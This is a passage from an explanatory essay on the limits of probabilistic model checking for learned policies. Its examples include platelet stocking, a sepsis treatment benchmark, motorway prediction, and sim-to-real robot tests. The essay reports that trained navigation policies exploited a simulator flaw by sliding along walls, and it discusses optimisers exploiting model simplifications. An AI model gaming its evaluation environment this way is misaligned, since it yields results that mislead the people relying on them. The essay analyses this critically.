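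The final statement needs both a bound and a confidence level, as in "with 95% confidence, the probability of an empty shelf within three steps is at most 3.3%." The 95% refers to the records. If many analysts each collected their own set, at least 95% of them would get a range that contains the shop's true probability. An analyst can raise the confidence level by accepting a wider range. But, as with doubt about the model, a failure bound of one in a million means little if the procedure that produced it may be wrong one time in twenty.

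Records also accumulate unevenly. The shop has low stock about a ninth of the time, so it takes roughly 9,500 steps to collect 1,060 orders.

In the platelet model, ordering and ageing are arithmetic, so the only unknowns are seven weekday demand distributions with 21 possible values each, or 147 probabilities. A year of records contains 52 of each weekday. With 95% confidence for all 147 together, Hoeffding's inequality gives each probability only to within 0.29. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to about 15% for a demand level never recorded on that weekday. The Poisson assumption in Gross's model leaves only one unknown per weekday, and 52 Tuesdays are enough to estimate a rate of 5 units to within about 12%. The Poisson formula then gives the probabilities of the busiest days, even if no such day was recorded.

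### A method for unknown MDPs

A result is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it lies within a stated distance of the truth with at least a stated confidence. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, presented a PAC algorithm that works in rounds and handles queries without a horizon on MDPs whose transition probabilities are unknown.

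1. Simulate the system many times from its start state (10,000 times per round in their tests), choosing actions that look best under the current bounds, and count every transition.
2. For each transition, subtract a margin from the observed fraction to get a cautious lower estimate. The margin is Hoeffding's, with 1 in place of 2 in the formula because only one side matters.
3. The lower estimates in a state add up to less than 1. For the lower bound on the result, treat the missing probability as never reaching the target. For the upper bound, treat it as always reaching it.
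4. Run interval iteration with these estimates.
5. If the two bounds at the start state are still too far apart, collect another round.

Ashok and colleagues illustrate this with an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. Suppose the first five tries give one hit and four misses. At an error allowance of 10%, the margin is 0.48. Subtracting it from the observed miss rate of 0.8 gives the dead end a probability of at least 0.32, so the upper bound on success falls to 0.68. After 500 tries the margin is below 0.05, and the bounds on success are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier PAC method would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

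The upper bound in interval iteration can get stuck on a group of states, so the algorithm has to decide whether the group has an exit that it hasn't seen yet. Ashok and colleagues make the same assumption as Akshay and colleagues, a known minimum, p_min, for every nonzero transition probability. The chance of missing an existing exit n times in a row is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, and the algorithm accepts that there is no exit after

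n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

tries, where δ is the error allowance for that transition. With p_min at one third and an allowance of 10%, six tries are enough.

The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. When it was given only p_min, the bounds came within 0.1 of each other on six benchmarks and made no progress on five. When it was also given the number of different states that could follow each action, the gap was below 0.1 on all 16. On a 272-state model, for instance, the extra information reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.009.

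An analyst who computes a 95% interval, finds it too wide, collects more data and tries again has another chance to miss the true probability in each round. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". It shows that if the analyst keeps recomputing a standard interval after every sample, the sequence will in general include one that excludes the true probability. Most published methods that work in rounds reuse their whole error allowance in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

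Ashok and colleagues avoid the error by halving the allowance each round, so that all rounds together stay within the total. But the shrinking allowance widens the intervals almost as fast as new data narrow them. If a state gets 100 samples in every round, its margin never falls below about 0.06. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, intervals designed to hold at every sample size simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

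These guarantees have conditions, and a blood bank would struggle with several of them:

- The list of states is finite, and the analyst knows the current state exactly at every step.
- Each time the system is in a given state and takes a given action, the next state is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- That distribution doesn't drift, either while the analyst collects data or afterwards.
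- The analyst knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability for those that are.
- The analyst can restart the system and try any action, including dangerous ones.

A blood bank will not deliberately run out of platelets to collect data, so it has to rely on its existing records. The drift condition also conflicts with the need for data, since a bank can enlarge its sample only by including older years. If demand grows by 2% a year, the average over the past ten years is about 9% below today's rate. Those ten years contain 520 Tuesdays, which give an interval of 4% either way. The interval therefore excludes today's rate, and adding an eleventh year would make it narrower and move it further from that rate.

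### What an absence of failures shows

If an event has probability p per sample, the chance that it does not occur in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 samples without the event show only that its probability is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n samples without the event, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of one in a million requires about three million samples if the event never occurs, and about 4.7 million if it occurs once. If each sample is one day of blood bank records, three million samples would cover more than 8,000 years.

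Samples alone can't establish that a transition's probability is zero, which is why *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions an assumed minimum probability. If every possible transition had a probability of at least 1%, then 299 samples without a given transition would rule it out at 95% confidence. The minimum has to come from knowledge of how the system works, such as the chemistry of a reaction or the rules of a protocol, rather than from those samples.

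A model can yield tiny probabilities from modest data because it multiplies the probabilities of individual steps. Suppose demand exceeds some level on 1% of days. If days are independent, the probability of four such days in a row is 1 in 100 million. If one busy day raises the chance of another to 10%, the probability is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. These two possibilities would be hard to distinguish from a year of records, which would contain about four busy days and, in either case, probably no two in a row. The stockout probability of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the best possible platelet policy is a product of this kind. It depends on the modelling assumption that days are independent, which no ordinary set of records could test for events this rare.

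### Motorway drivers and the shape of the tail

An analyst can estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them by fitting a standard distribution to common events and using its tail, as with the Poisson assumption for platelets. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested this on drone recordings of cars on German motorways. A model uses the first two seconds of a car's path and the positions of the surrounding traffic to predict a region that should contain the rest of the path, except with a chosen probability. A violation means the car left this region, which is much less serious than a collision.

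Cheng and colleagues tested the models under favourable conditions. They trained them on situations that closely resembled the test situations, gave them each car's target lane, and counted violations only within two seconds, since a self-driving car would replan by then. Even so, the common Gaussian (bell-curve) models were roughly right only for violation rates of 1% or more. Below that, the observed rate was far from the predicted rate. Combining two, three or four Gaussians did not help. Drivers nearly always keep to their lane but occasionally swerve out of it, and a bell curve fitted to the usual behaviour does not capture the swerves.

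More data doesn't correct the error from assuming the wrong distribution shape. In a further test, Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial points from a known distribution that was not quite Gaussian, then drew 10 million new points. At low violation rates, there were about ten times as many violations as predicted, and a larger training set made no difference. A different departure from the Gaussian shape made the predictions too cautious, so an analyst who doesn't know the true shape can't tell whether the model overestimates or underestimates violations.

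Cheng and colleagues also tried a method that assumes no shape and draws the smallest region containing the required share of recorded paths. It failed at low violation rates for lack of data, because almost no recorded path lies outside such a region. The data it needed grew in proportion to one over the violation rate, as the rule of three would suggest. Projected to a rate of 1 in 100 million, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection goes far beyond the range they could measure, but the rule of three makes a much smaller requirement unlikely for any method that relies on data alone.

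They chose 1 in 100 million because a planner makes a new prediction every few seconds. The lowest rate they found in published work on safe navigation was 1 in 1,000. At that rate per ten-second plan, a system would have a violation about every three hours.

Physical knowledge can supply part of what the data lack. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study simulators with adjustable settings, such as masses and friction, which an engineer fits to records from the real system. They prove that the fitted settings approach the true ones as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that the records are independent draws, that no other settings explain them equally well, and that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly. They show how to weaken the independence assumption, but the weaker version still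 excludes drift. The assumption of an exact match failed on the motorway, where no Gaussian matched the drivers. The theorem also gives no error margin for a particular number of records.

An analyst can also leave probabilities unspecified where data are missing. Junges, Jansen and colleagues, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, built an MDP of a person walking along a path from a model that others had learned from virtual-reality experiments. The MDP gives each movement a probability in situations the experiments covered and leaves the movement as an open choice in the rest. The checker then computes the highest and lowest probability of a collision over all choices. If the two figures are close, the missing data make little difference. If they are far apart, the choices that produce them show which situations to record next.

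### The sepsis policy

Gross's study of sepsis treatment started from a model estimated almost entirely from records. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Kartik Choudhary, Dhawal Gupta and Philip Thomas built the model as a public benchmark, using data on about 17,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. It sorts patients' conditions into 716 clusters according to 47 measurements, from age to blood chemistry. At each step a policy chooses one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. The model classifies patients as having survived or died based on their outcome at 90 days.

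Gross first computed the lowest and highest survival probabilities that any policy could achieve in this model, which are 0.633 and 0.8751. The trained network reached the maximum. This was not hard, because the network began by copying the optimal policy that Storm had computed on the same model. In the 25,000 training episodes that followed, a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one.

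Gross reports no survival figure for the doctors who treated these patients, so the 0.8751 can't be called an improvement on their care. Comparing the two would require the doctors' results both in the records and in the model, since the clustering alone could raise or lower every policy's modelled survival.

Gross contrasts the exact probability with earlier evaluations of sepsis policies, which estimated survival by giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would. Those estimates vary with the sample and come with no formal guarantee. But the model's transition probabilities are also estimated from a sample, so the exact probability has the same kind of variation, which is left unreported. Even the plain survival rate of 17,000 patients would have a margin of about half a percentage point, so the last two digits of 0.8751 carry no information about patients.

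Even 17,000 patients also provide few observations for each combination of state and treatment. The model has 717 states, including an artificial starting state, and 25 treatments, which makes about 17,900 combinations. If each patient contributed 20 decisions, each combination would have 19 on average. Some would have far fewer, since doctors rarely give, for example, the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient who is nearly well. If doctors gave a treatment three times in some state and the patient improved each time, the estimated chance of improvement would be 100%, but at 95% confidence the true chance could be as low as 37%.

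Larger samples would fix that problem but not confounding, which arises when doctors choose treatments for reasons that the model doesn't record. In an invented example, half the patients in a cluster are mildly ill and have a 90% chance of survival, and the other half are severely ill and have a 50% chance. The model doesn't separate the two groups, but the doctors do, and they give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug has no effect. Survival is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, among treated patients and 82% among untreated patients. More records would narrow the intervals around these figures but not correct them. A policy optimised on them would withhold the drug, even if the drug raised every patient's survival by 5 points.

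In about a third of the model's states, the sepsis policy gives one of the two highest doses of fluids and no vasopressors. It gives the highest dose of both in only 2.8% of states. This pattern may be good medicine, or it may reflect doctors keeping vasopressors for the sickest patients. No check that uses only the model can distinguish between these explanations.

Gross also found that the network's most important input in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Removing this input lowered survival more than removing any other. Gross suspects that the policy has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. In the records, the last dose is informative because a doctor chose it after seeing the patient. When the policy chooses the doses, the last dose no longer reflects a doctor's judgement.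 Alternatively, the network may simply have used the fluid dose to tell states apart, since it received only 717 different inputs, one for each state. Either way, the policy's behaviour on a real patient, whose measurements match no cluster average exactly, is unknown.

Gross lists the loss of detail from clustering and the age of the data as limitations, and repeats Choudhary and colleagues' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

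### Why a policy looks best on its own model

The search for an optimal policy makes estimation errors worse, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose 25 treatments for a condition all have a true survival rate of 80%, and doctors tried each on 20 patients. By chance, the best-looking treatment will have an observed survival rate of about 95% on average. An optimiser picks that treatment, and a check on the same data gives about the same figure instead of the true 80%.

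Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and researchers who optimise policies in simulators call it simulation optimisation bias. The general argument is short. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, for instance its survival probability, and let E(π) be its estimated value. Suppose that each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy, so on average it is at least the true value of the best policy. That in turn is at least the true value of whichever policy the optimiser picked:

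average of max E(π) ≥ max V(π) ≥ V(picked policy).

So the checked value of the chosen policy is too high on average, unless the estimates contain no noise or the same policy is always chosen. If the value is a probability of failure, the checked value is too low. The bias grows with the number of options and shrinks with more data. The sepsis model has 25 options in each of hundreds of states. The inequality holds only approximately for long-run probabilities, because they depend nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, so their estimates are not exactly right on average.

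An interval MDP removes this bias from the bound. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the computed bound is valid for every policy, including one chosen after seeing the data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* uses this property to give a lower bound on a policy's real performance. However, the resulting claim is much weaker. For the 25 treatments, Hoeffding intervals with 95% overall confidence would put the best-looking treatment's survival rate at 56% or more, which is true but not very informative.

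The platelet model has less noise of this kind, since Gross took the demand rates as given instead of estimating thousands of probabilities. But the optimiser can also exploit the model's simplifications. Every order in the model arrives the next morning, so a policy loses nothing by keeping stock low and relying on the next delivery. If real deliveries are sometimes late, the policy has learned to keep stock at levels that are safe only in the model, and checking it on that model can't reveal the problem.

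### Whether any imperfect model is safe to optimise against

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. It defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ under one model and a lower value under the other. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Bias in an estimate doesn't by itself make a model exploitable, since a model that overstated every policy's survival probability by two percentage points would still rank the policies correctly.

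The main theorem shows that exploitation is almost unavoidable. If the two models rank some policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, then any set of policies that contains an open region has a pair that the models rank in opposite orders. A set contains an open region if it includes some policy and all policies that differ from it by small changes in action probabilities.

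The proof is based on how the two values respond to small changes in the policy. At each policy, each value has a direction of change that increases it fastest.

- If these directions differ for the two models, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are the pair.
- If the directions agree at every policy where both exist, the two models rank all policies identically, which the theorem has excluded.

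This second step works because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and two such ratios that agree throughout a small region of policies agree for all policies.

The theorem also covers sets that exclude bad policies, such as all policies within some margin of the best, and sets of nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't cover a finite list of candidate policies. An earlier theorem about reward functions guarantees that, for a finite list and under mild conditions, some inaccurate reward function can be substituted without harm. The paper shows by counterexample that those conditions are not enough for transition models.

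The theorem doesn't say how large the disagreement is, and two policies that differ by a millionth of a unit of reward are enough to satisfy it. A second result therefore considers only disagreements in which each model prefers its own favourite by more than a margin ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a total variation distance of at most d between the models' transition probabilities, no such disagreement exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

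H = ( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/d ) ) / 2.

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. For an effective horizon of 100 steps and a margin of 1, which is 1% of the highest possible total, d can be at most about 0.0001. If d is 0.087, the distance produced by a 10% error in Tuesday's demand rate, the guarantee holds only for effective horizons up to about four steps. The bound is tight, so some pairs of models that exceed it disagree by more than the margin, though many don't.

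### Checking on a separately built model

A simple remedy for the optimiser's curse is to split the records in half, train the policy on a model built from one half and check it on a model built from the other. The treatment chosen from the 25 has an observed survival rate of about 95% in the first half because of luck, which doesn't carry over to 20 new patients, where its survival rate averages 80%. The drawback is that each model has only half the data, so its intervals are about 1.4 times as wide.

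COOL-MC can already train a policy in an environment from one source and check it on a model from another. The sepsis study could have trained its policy on a model of 8,500 patients and checked it on a model of the other 8,500. The difference between the policy's survival probabilities on the two models would have shown how much of the 0.8751 came from fitting noise.

Splitting the data this way doesn't remove errors that both halves share. The doctors in both halves gave vasopressors to sicker patients, so the confounding is identical. Both models would also use the same clusters and the same 47 measurements, and describe medicine before 2013. Records from another hospital would differ in some of these respects, and a model built by people who chose their own states and distributions would differ in more. The less the two models have in common, the more kinds of error can show up as a difference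 between their results.

If an analyst checks 50 policies on the second model and publishes the best result, that result is again too good on average, because the analyst used the same model to select the policy and to evaluate it. To avoid this, the analyst can decide in advance how many policies to check and divide the error allowance among them, or reserve a third set of records for evaluating the selected policy.

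## What the model leaves out, and how simulated results compare with real ones

Two models built from separate records can share an omission. If neither includes a transition for a delivery van breaking down, both assign a breakdown zero probability, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Logicians call the assumption that anything missing from a description is impossible a closed-world assumption. A Markov chain makes this assumption because the probabilities of the listed next states add up to 1, which leaves no probability for an unlisted one.

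### Events without a state

Suppose that about once every five years a contaminated batch forces the blood bank to throw out its whole stock. Gross's model has no such event. The chance of one within 100 days is about 5.3%, which is more than the 2.9% chance of an empty shelf from everything in the model, and including it would raise that 2.9% to about 8.1%. For the best possible policy, whose computed probability of an empty shelf is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, contamination would make up practically all of the risk.

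Better computation can't reveal an event that the model leaves out, such as a recall. Exact fractions and certificates remove errors in the probability computed for the listed states, and an interval model varies only the transitions it already has. Records may also miss the event, because one that happens every five years on average is absent from about 82% of one-year records. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) states that verification can prove that a model contains no bugs but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

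Some proofs require the modeller to state what the model leaves out. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), a rescue robot searches a grid for a person. The proof that it eventually finds the person assumes that the sensors work, the motors work and the person stays in one square. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. A probabilistic model can contain the same assumption without anyone stating it. If the modeller gives the person a fixed position, the checker returns a probability of success, and the output doesn't show that the person can't move. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) reports that formal models of robots often ignore the environment, or assume that it is static and that the designers know it in advance.

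### Missing variables, people who adapt, and drift

A model can have a state for every event and still lack a variable that affects how likely the events are. Gross's model records the day of the week but not public holidays. The hypothetical bank that starts a Saturday with 13 units, none about to expire, has an empty shelf by Monday with probability 0.2%. If Monday is a holiday, with Sunday's demand rate and no ordering, the stock has to last until Tuesday's order arrives on Wednesday, and the shelf is already empty on Tuesday morning with probability 7.7%. As long as the modeller groups holiday Mondays with ordinary ones, more records would only give a more precise average of the two.

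People cause a different problem because they can respond to the policy. An MDP uses the same transition probabilities Tr(s, a, s′) whatever the policy, so it can represent people who react to today's order but not people who react to the bank's reputation. Suppose hospitals learn that the shelf is sometimes bare on Mondays and start to collect half of Monday's platelets on Friday. Friday's demand rises by about 3 units. The policy has already chosen Friday's order before that demand arrives, so a weekend that would have started with 13 units starts with 10. The chance of an empty shelf by Monday rises from 0.2% to 3.2%. The old records can't show this behaviour because it starts only after the policy goes live.

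Seshia and colleagues count people among the hardest parts of an environment to model. One approach they discuss is to learn what people want from their recorded behaviour, but this works only as well as the data and the designer's choice of features allow. The behaviour was also recorded while people were dealing with whatever system was there before.

A model that was right when it was built can become wrong as conditions drift. If demand grows by 2% a year, it will be about 10% above the model's rates after five years, an error that nearly doubles the chance of a shortage in the earlier Wednesday example. The bank's weekly counts would reveal this drift, but the computed 2.9% stays the same as the model ages.

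### What the label "empty" picks out

Even a model with all the states it needs can leave out an event if no label marks that event. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem for robots that follow instructions, where a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents what the instructor meant.

The platelet label has this problem, although Gross's paper does not discuss it. An order arrives in the same transition that serves the day's demand, so a Wednesday shortage with an order on its way never counts as "empty".

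On this reading, the 2.9% is the probability that the bank opens with nothing on the shelf on at least one morning in 100 days. An order placed on Monday arrives on Tuesday, so if the shelf is empty on Monday morning, all of that day's demand goes unmet, 26 pools on average. If it is empty on Sunday morning, Sunday's 13 pools go unmet as well. The 2.9% covers only failures like these, in which a whole day's demand goes unmet.

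The same reading changes how to interpret the 1.5% that Gross computed for stockouts in which stock never falls below 5 units beforehand. Gross attributes these to "a single demand spike", but under the model's rate, demand is 5 or more on 23% of Sundays, which is enough to empty a shelf that starts the day with 5 units. The other half of the stockouts don't necessarily give a planner time to act either. If stock first drops below 5 on a Saturday, the planner sees the warning but can't order until Monday.

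Gross's training penalty already includes the missing quantity, the expected unmet demand in each state, calculated from the stock and the demand distribution. A model checker can sum this along the chain, so the bank could compute the expected number of pools short in 100 days without changing the model's states. The training results give a rough upper limit on the shortage. The best average penalty was 47.13 per episode, and each unit short adds 5 points. If that average is a plain sum over the episode, the policy left at most 9.4 units of demand unmet on average, or about 38 pools out of the roughly 2,060 that patients needed. The true figure is lower because part of the penalty came from expired stock.

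To get the probability of any shortage, the modeller would add a yes/no variable that switches on when demand exceeds stock and label the states where it is on. This at most doubles the number of states.

### Making room for unlisted events

A modeller who accepts that the list is incomplete can add a catch-all failure state. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, did this for a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles. They sampled runs of the trained policy and sorted every moment by risk. More than 3 metres from the nearest obstacle counted as negligible risk, and closer distances fell into three bands of rising risk. They added one more state for any unexpected end to a run from which the robot could not recover. Because this state is defined by its outcome, it covers causes that nobody had thought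 of. They then counted the transitions between the states and gave the resulting chain to a model checker.

An estimate from sampled runs covers a cause of failure only if that cause occurred in those runs. Dong and colleagues used 300 runs, by which point their results had stabilized, and did not compute confidence intervals. Stable results show that the sampling noise is small, but rare causes may still be missing, since a failure that never occurred in 300 runs could have a probability of up to about 1% per run. A cause that the simulator doesn't include can't occur in any number of simulated runs.

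The alternative is to set the probability of the catch-all state by judgement. Suppose the platelet model gave each day a small probability of an unlisted disaster. Gross uses a 5% limit on stockouts within 200 steps as an example of a requirement. The trained policy already accounts for 2.9%, so unlisted disasters would have to happen less than about once in 12 years to stay within the limit. The checker can't supply evidence that they are that rare, but the bank can investigate that specific claim.

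A modeller can also leave the unknown part open and let the checker choose the worst case. This needs a list of options but no probabilities, and the worst case can be far too severe. If any delivery may fail, the checker will make every delivery fail, and the shelf is empty within five days with probability 1. The result can still be too severe when the number of failures is limited. Suppose the hypothetical bank's 13 units on Saturday include 8 that arrived that morning. Losing that one delivery raises the chance of an empty shelf by Monday from 0.2% to 56%. If one delivery in 100 days may fail, the checker will choose one on such a weekend, whereas real vans break down on random days. The result is a valid bound for a bank with at most one failed delivery in that period, but it doesn't estimate the risk, and someone still has to justify the limit of one.

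Modellers outside probabilistic checking often go further and deliberately make the whole environment model too permissive. In *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Jiang (2021) automate this for models in which events happen within time limits. Their example is a self-driving car at a crossing with traffic lights and one pedestrian, where the car and the pedestrian must never cross at the same time. Experts write realistic models of different pedestrians. The software then merges them into one model that allows each event at any time between the earliest and latest times found in any of them. If one pedestrian takes 5 to 10 seconds to cross and another takes 12 to 20, the merged pedestrian can take any time from 5 to 20 seconds, including 11, which neither original model allows.

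The software checks the car against the most permissive model first. If the car is safe there, it is safe with every pedestrian the experts described and many others. If not, the software tries narrower models until the car passes one or the software reaches the experts' original models. It then returns the failures for the experts to judge. This deals with the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues expect from permissive models, because the experts can tell whether the pedestrian in each failure is realistic.

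Chen and Jiang overstate the result when they write that a car that passes the most permissive model is safe under "all possible environment conditions". The merged models differ from the originals only in their timing and in which signals an event has to wait for, so the merged pedestrian can cross at odd moments, but there is still only one pedestrian. No version has a state for a cyclist or for a second pedestrian behind the first.

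### A verified racing car in a real corridor

Few studies have tested a formally verified neural policy on a real machine and published the failures. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone can't ensure that an autonomous robot behaves correctly, a common reason for using proofs. An experiment from the same year found that a proof alone can't ensure this either.

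Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, studied a small racing car that drives through corridors with right-angled turns. A neural network steers it using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. In their model, each beam returns the distance to the wall it would hit, given the car's position and the corridor's geometry. They trained 12 controllers with 21 beams each, half with the learning algorithm DDPG and half with the related TD3. They tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a 7-second run from anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide starting range. This was a yes-or-no proof about all paths, without probabilities. It succeeded for seven of the controllers. For the others, the tool crashed or ran out of time, which doesn't mean they were unsafe.

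The real corridor had the same dimensions as the modeled one but also contained reflective surfaces. When a beam bounced off one, the sensor registered open space where there was a wall. Ivanov and colleagues drove each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered, and counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
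|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proof succeeded | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proof succeeded | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The proofs implied no crashes for the seven verified policies, but these controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and 23 of 70 with them uncovered. The proofs also failed to separate good controllers from bad ones. With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%. With them uncovered, the two verified DDPG controllers did worse than most of the unverified ones. Six DDPG controllers are too few to conclude that proofs tend to succeed for worse controllers, but here the training algorithm was a much better guide to safety than a successful proof.

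The effort the proofs took was more informative. The tool had to divide the starting range into slices, and a network that needs thinner slices reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. The TD3 proofs with 21 beams worked with slices of 0.5 centimetres. The two DDPG proofs needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, and those two controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 uncovered runs.

Ivanov and colleagues then added the missing event to the simulation by deleting five random beams near the turn. Four of the controllers were now safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real track they had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs, in the same order. The simulated and real rates still differ, but the simulation now separates the two fragile controllers from the two robust ones. Someone had to watch the car crash and inspect its sensor data to know which event to add. *Data-Driven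 Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated such false gaps as noise that an adversary controls, and used a classifier to model that noise for verification.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether a simulator can at least rank policies correctly. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three arrangements of obstacles and imported the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They ran nine navigation models, all trained in simulation, on the same trips in the simulator and on a wheeled robot. Half of the 810 runs were real and took about 40 hours, while the simulated half took less than a minute.

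They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if real results rise exactly linearly with simulated results and 0 if there is no linear relationship. With the simulator settings from a 2019 research competition, r was 0.18 for the success rate. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, r was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

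Much of the error came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. The trained policies had learned to use this by pressing into walls and sliding round corners, sometimes taking routes shorter than any legal path. A checked model can include a false transition like this as easily as it can omit a true one, and a policy optimised in that model is likely to exploit the false transition.

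Kadian and colleagues tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off at each of 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With no sliding and no movement error, r rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the reversals fell from 9 to 5. Adding movement error made the predictions worse, probably because the error model didn't match this robot. The average route score of the nine models was 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the original simulation and 0.52 in the tuned one, so the tuned simulator slightly underestimated real performance. The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the best of the 22 settings was chosen using the same nine models and the same room that produced them.

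### Simulated and real success rates since 2025

Both of those experiments are old. Recent comparisons mostly concern robot arms that pick up, pack or arrange objects, and researchers now often build the simulation from images of the real scene. Simulated and real results agree much better in these comparisons, especially in how they rank the policies.

Three of these studies found errors in level alongside a mostly correct ranking:

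- *DREAM* (2026) ran three policies on two tasks, in a reconstructed scene and on the robot. The simulation ranked the policies correctly both times, with r at 0.98 and 0.99, but it put success 7 to 14 percentage points too low in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, simulated and real success were equal.
- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) replaced the physics engine with a learned model and tested four kinds of policy on four tasks. On three of the tasks it found a slight systematic bias in the success level. The comparison between strong and weak policies mostly carried over.
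- *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed policies through training. In one case, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training iterations and fell sharply by 7,000. For some other policies the curves had the same shape but different heights.

In *WorldComposer* (2026), which covers three tasks, simulated success rates both correlated with real ones (r = 0.91) and were close to them in value. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an r of 0.96 for picking up objects, against real results from 752 tasks, and a rank correlation, which compares only the order, of 0.98. For opening and closing things, it had fewer real trials and larger margins of error. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked only one task with three policies, of which two succeeded and one failed in both settings. The paper says it stopped there because a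 fair test needs a real scene that matches the simulated one in structure, texture and camera position, which is very hard to build.

A correlation r near 1 between simulated and real success rates is limited evidence for a safety probability, because r doesn't measure whether the rates are equal. If the real success rates of three policies are 20%, 40% and 80% and the simulator returns 10%, 20% and 40%, r is exactly 1. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), r is also unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly.

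Many studies therefore add a measure called mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines a policy's violation as the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy the simulator misranks against it, and averages the violations over all policies. If the real rates are 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator swaps the last two, the violations are 0, 10 and 10 points, so the average is 6.7. The measure is zero for *DREAM*, but it would also be zero for a simulator that halved every success rate.

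Pooling several tasks can inflate r. If every policy succeeds about 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, a simulator that reproduces only this difference will have a high r but won't show which policy is better. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of four training methods and four tasks. It reports an r of 0.971 when the methods learned from robot data alone and 0.894 when they also had the maximum amount of human demonstrations, with rank correlations of 0.940 and 0.851. Part of this agreement may come from differences between tasks rather than between methods, though the benchmark also examines each task separately.

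*X2Real* (2026) correlates simulated and real success across tasks for a single policy, so its result doesn't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. For general handling tasks r was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included, because the policy did badly on them in simulation. The paper still concludes that the simulator is adequate for evaluating real performance, but at r = 0.74 simulated success accounts for only about 55% of the variation in real success. In general tasks the policy often recovers from a mistake by trying again, and the paper attributes the drop to the serious consequences of mistakes in precision tasks. Safety questions tend to concern mistakes that a policy can't correct by trying again.

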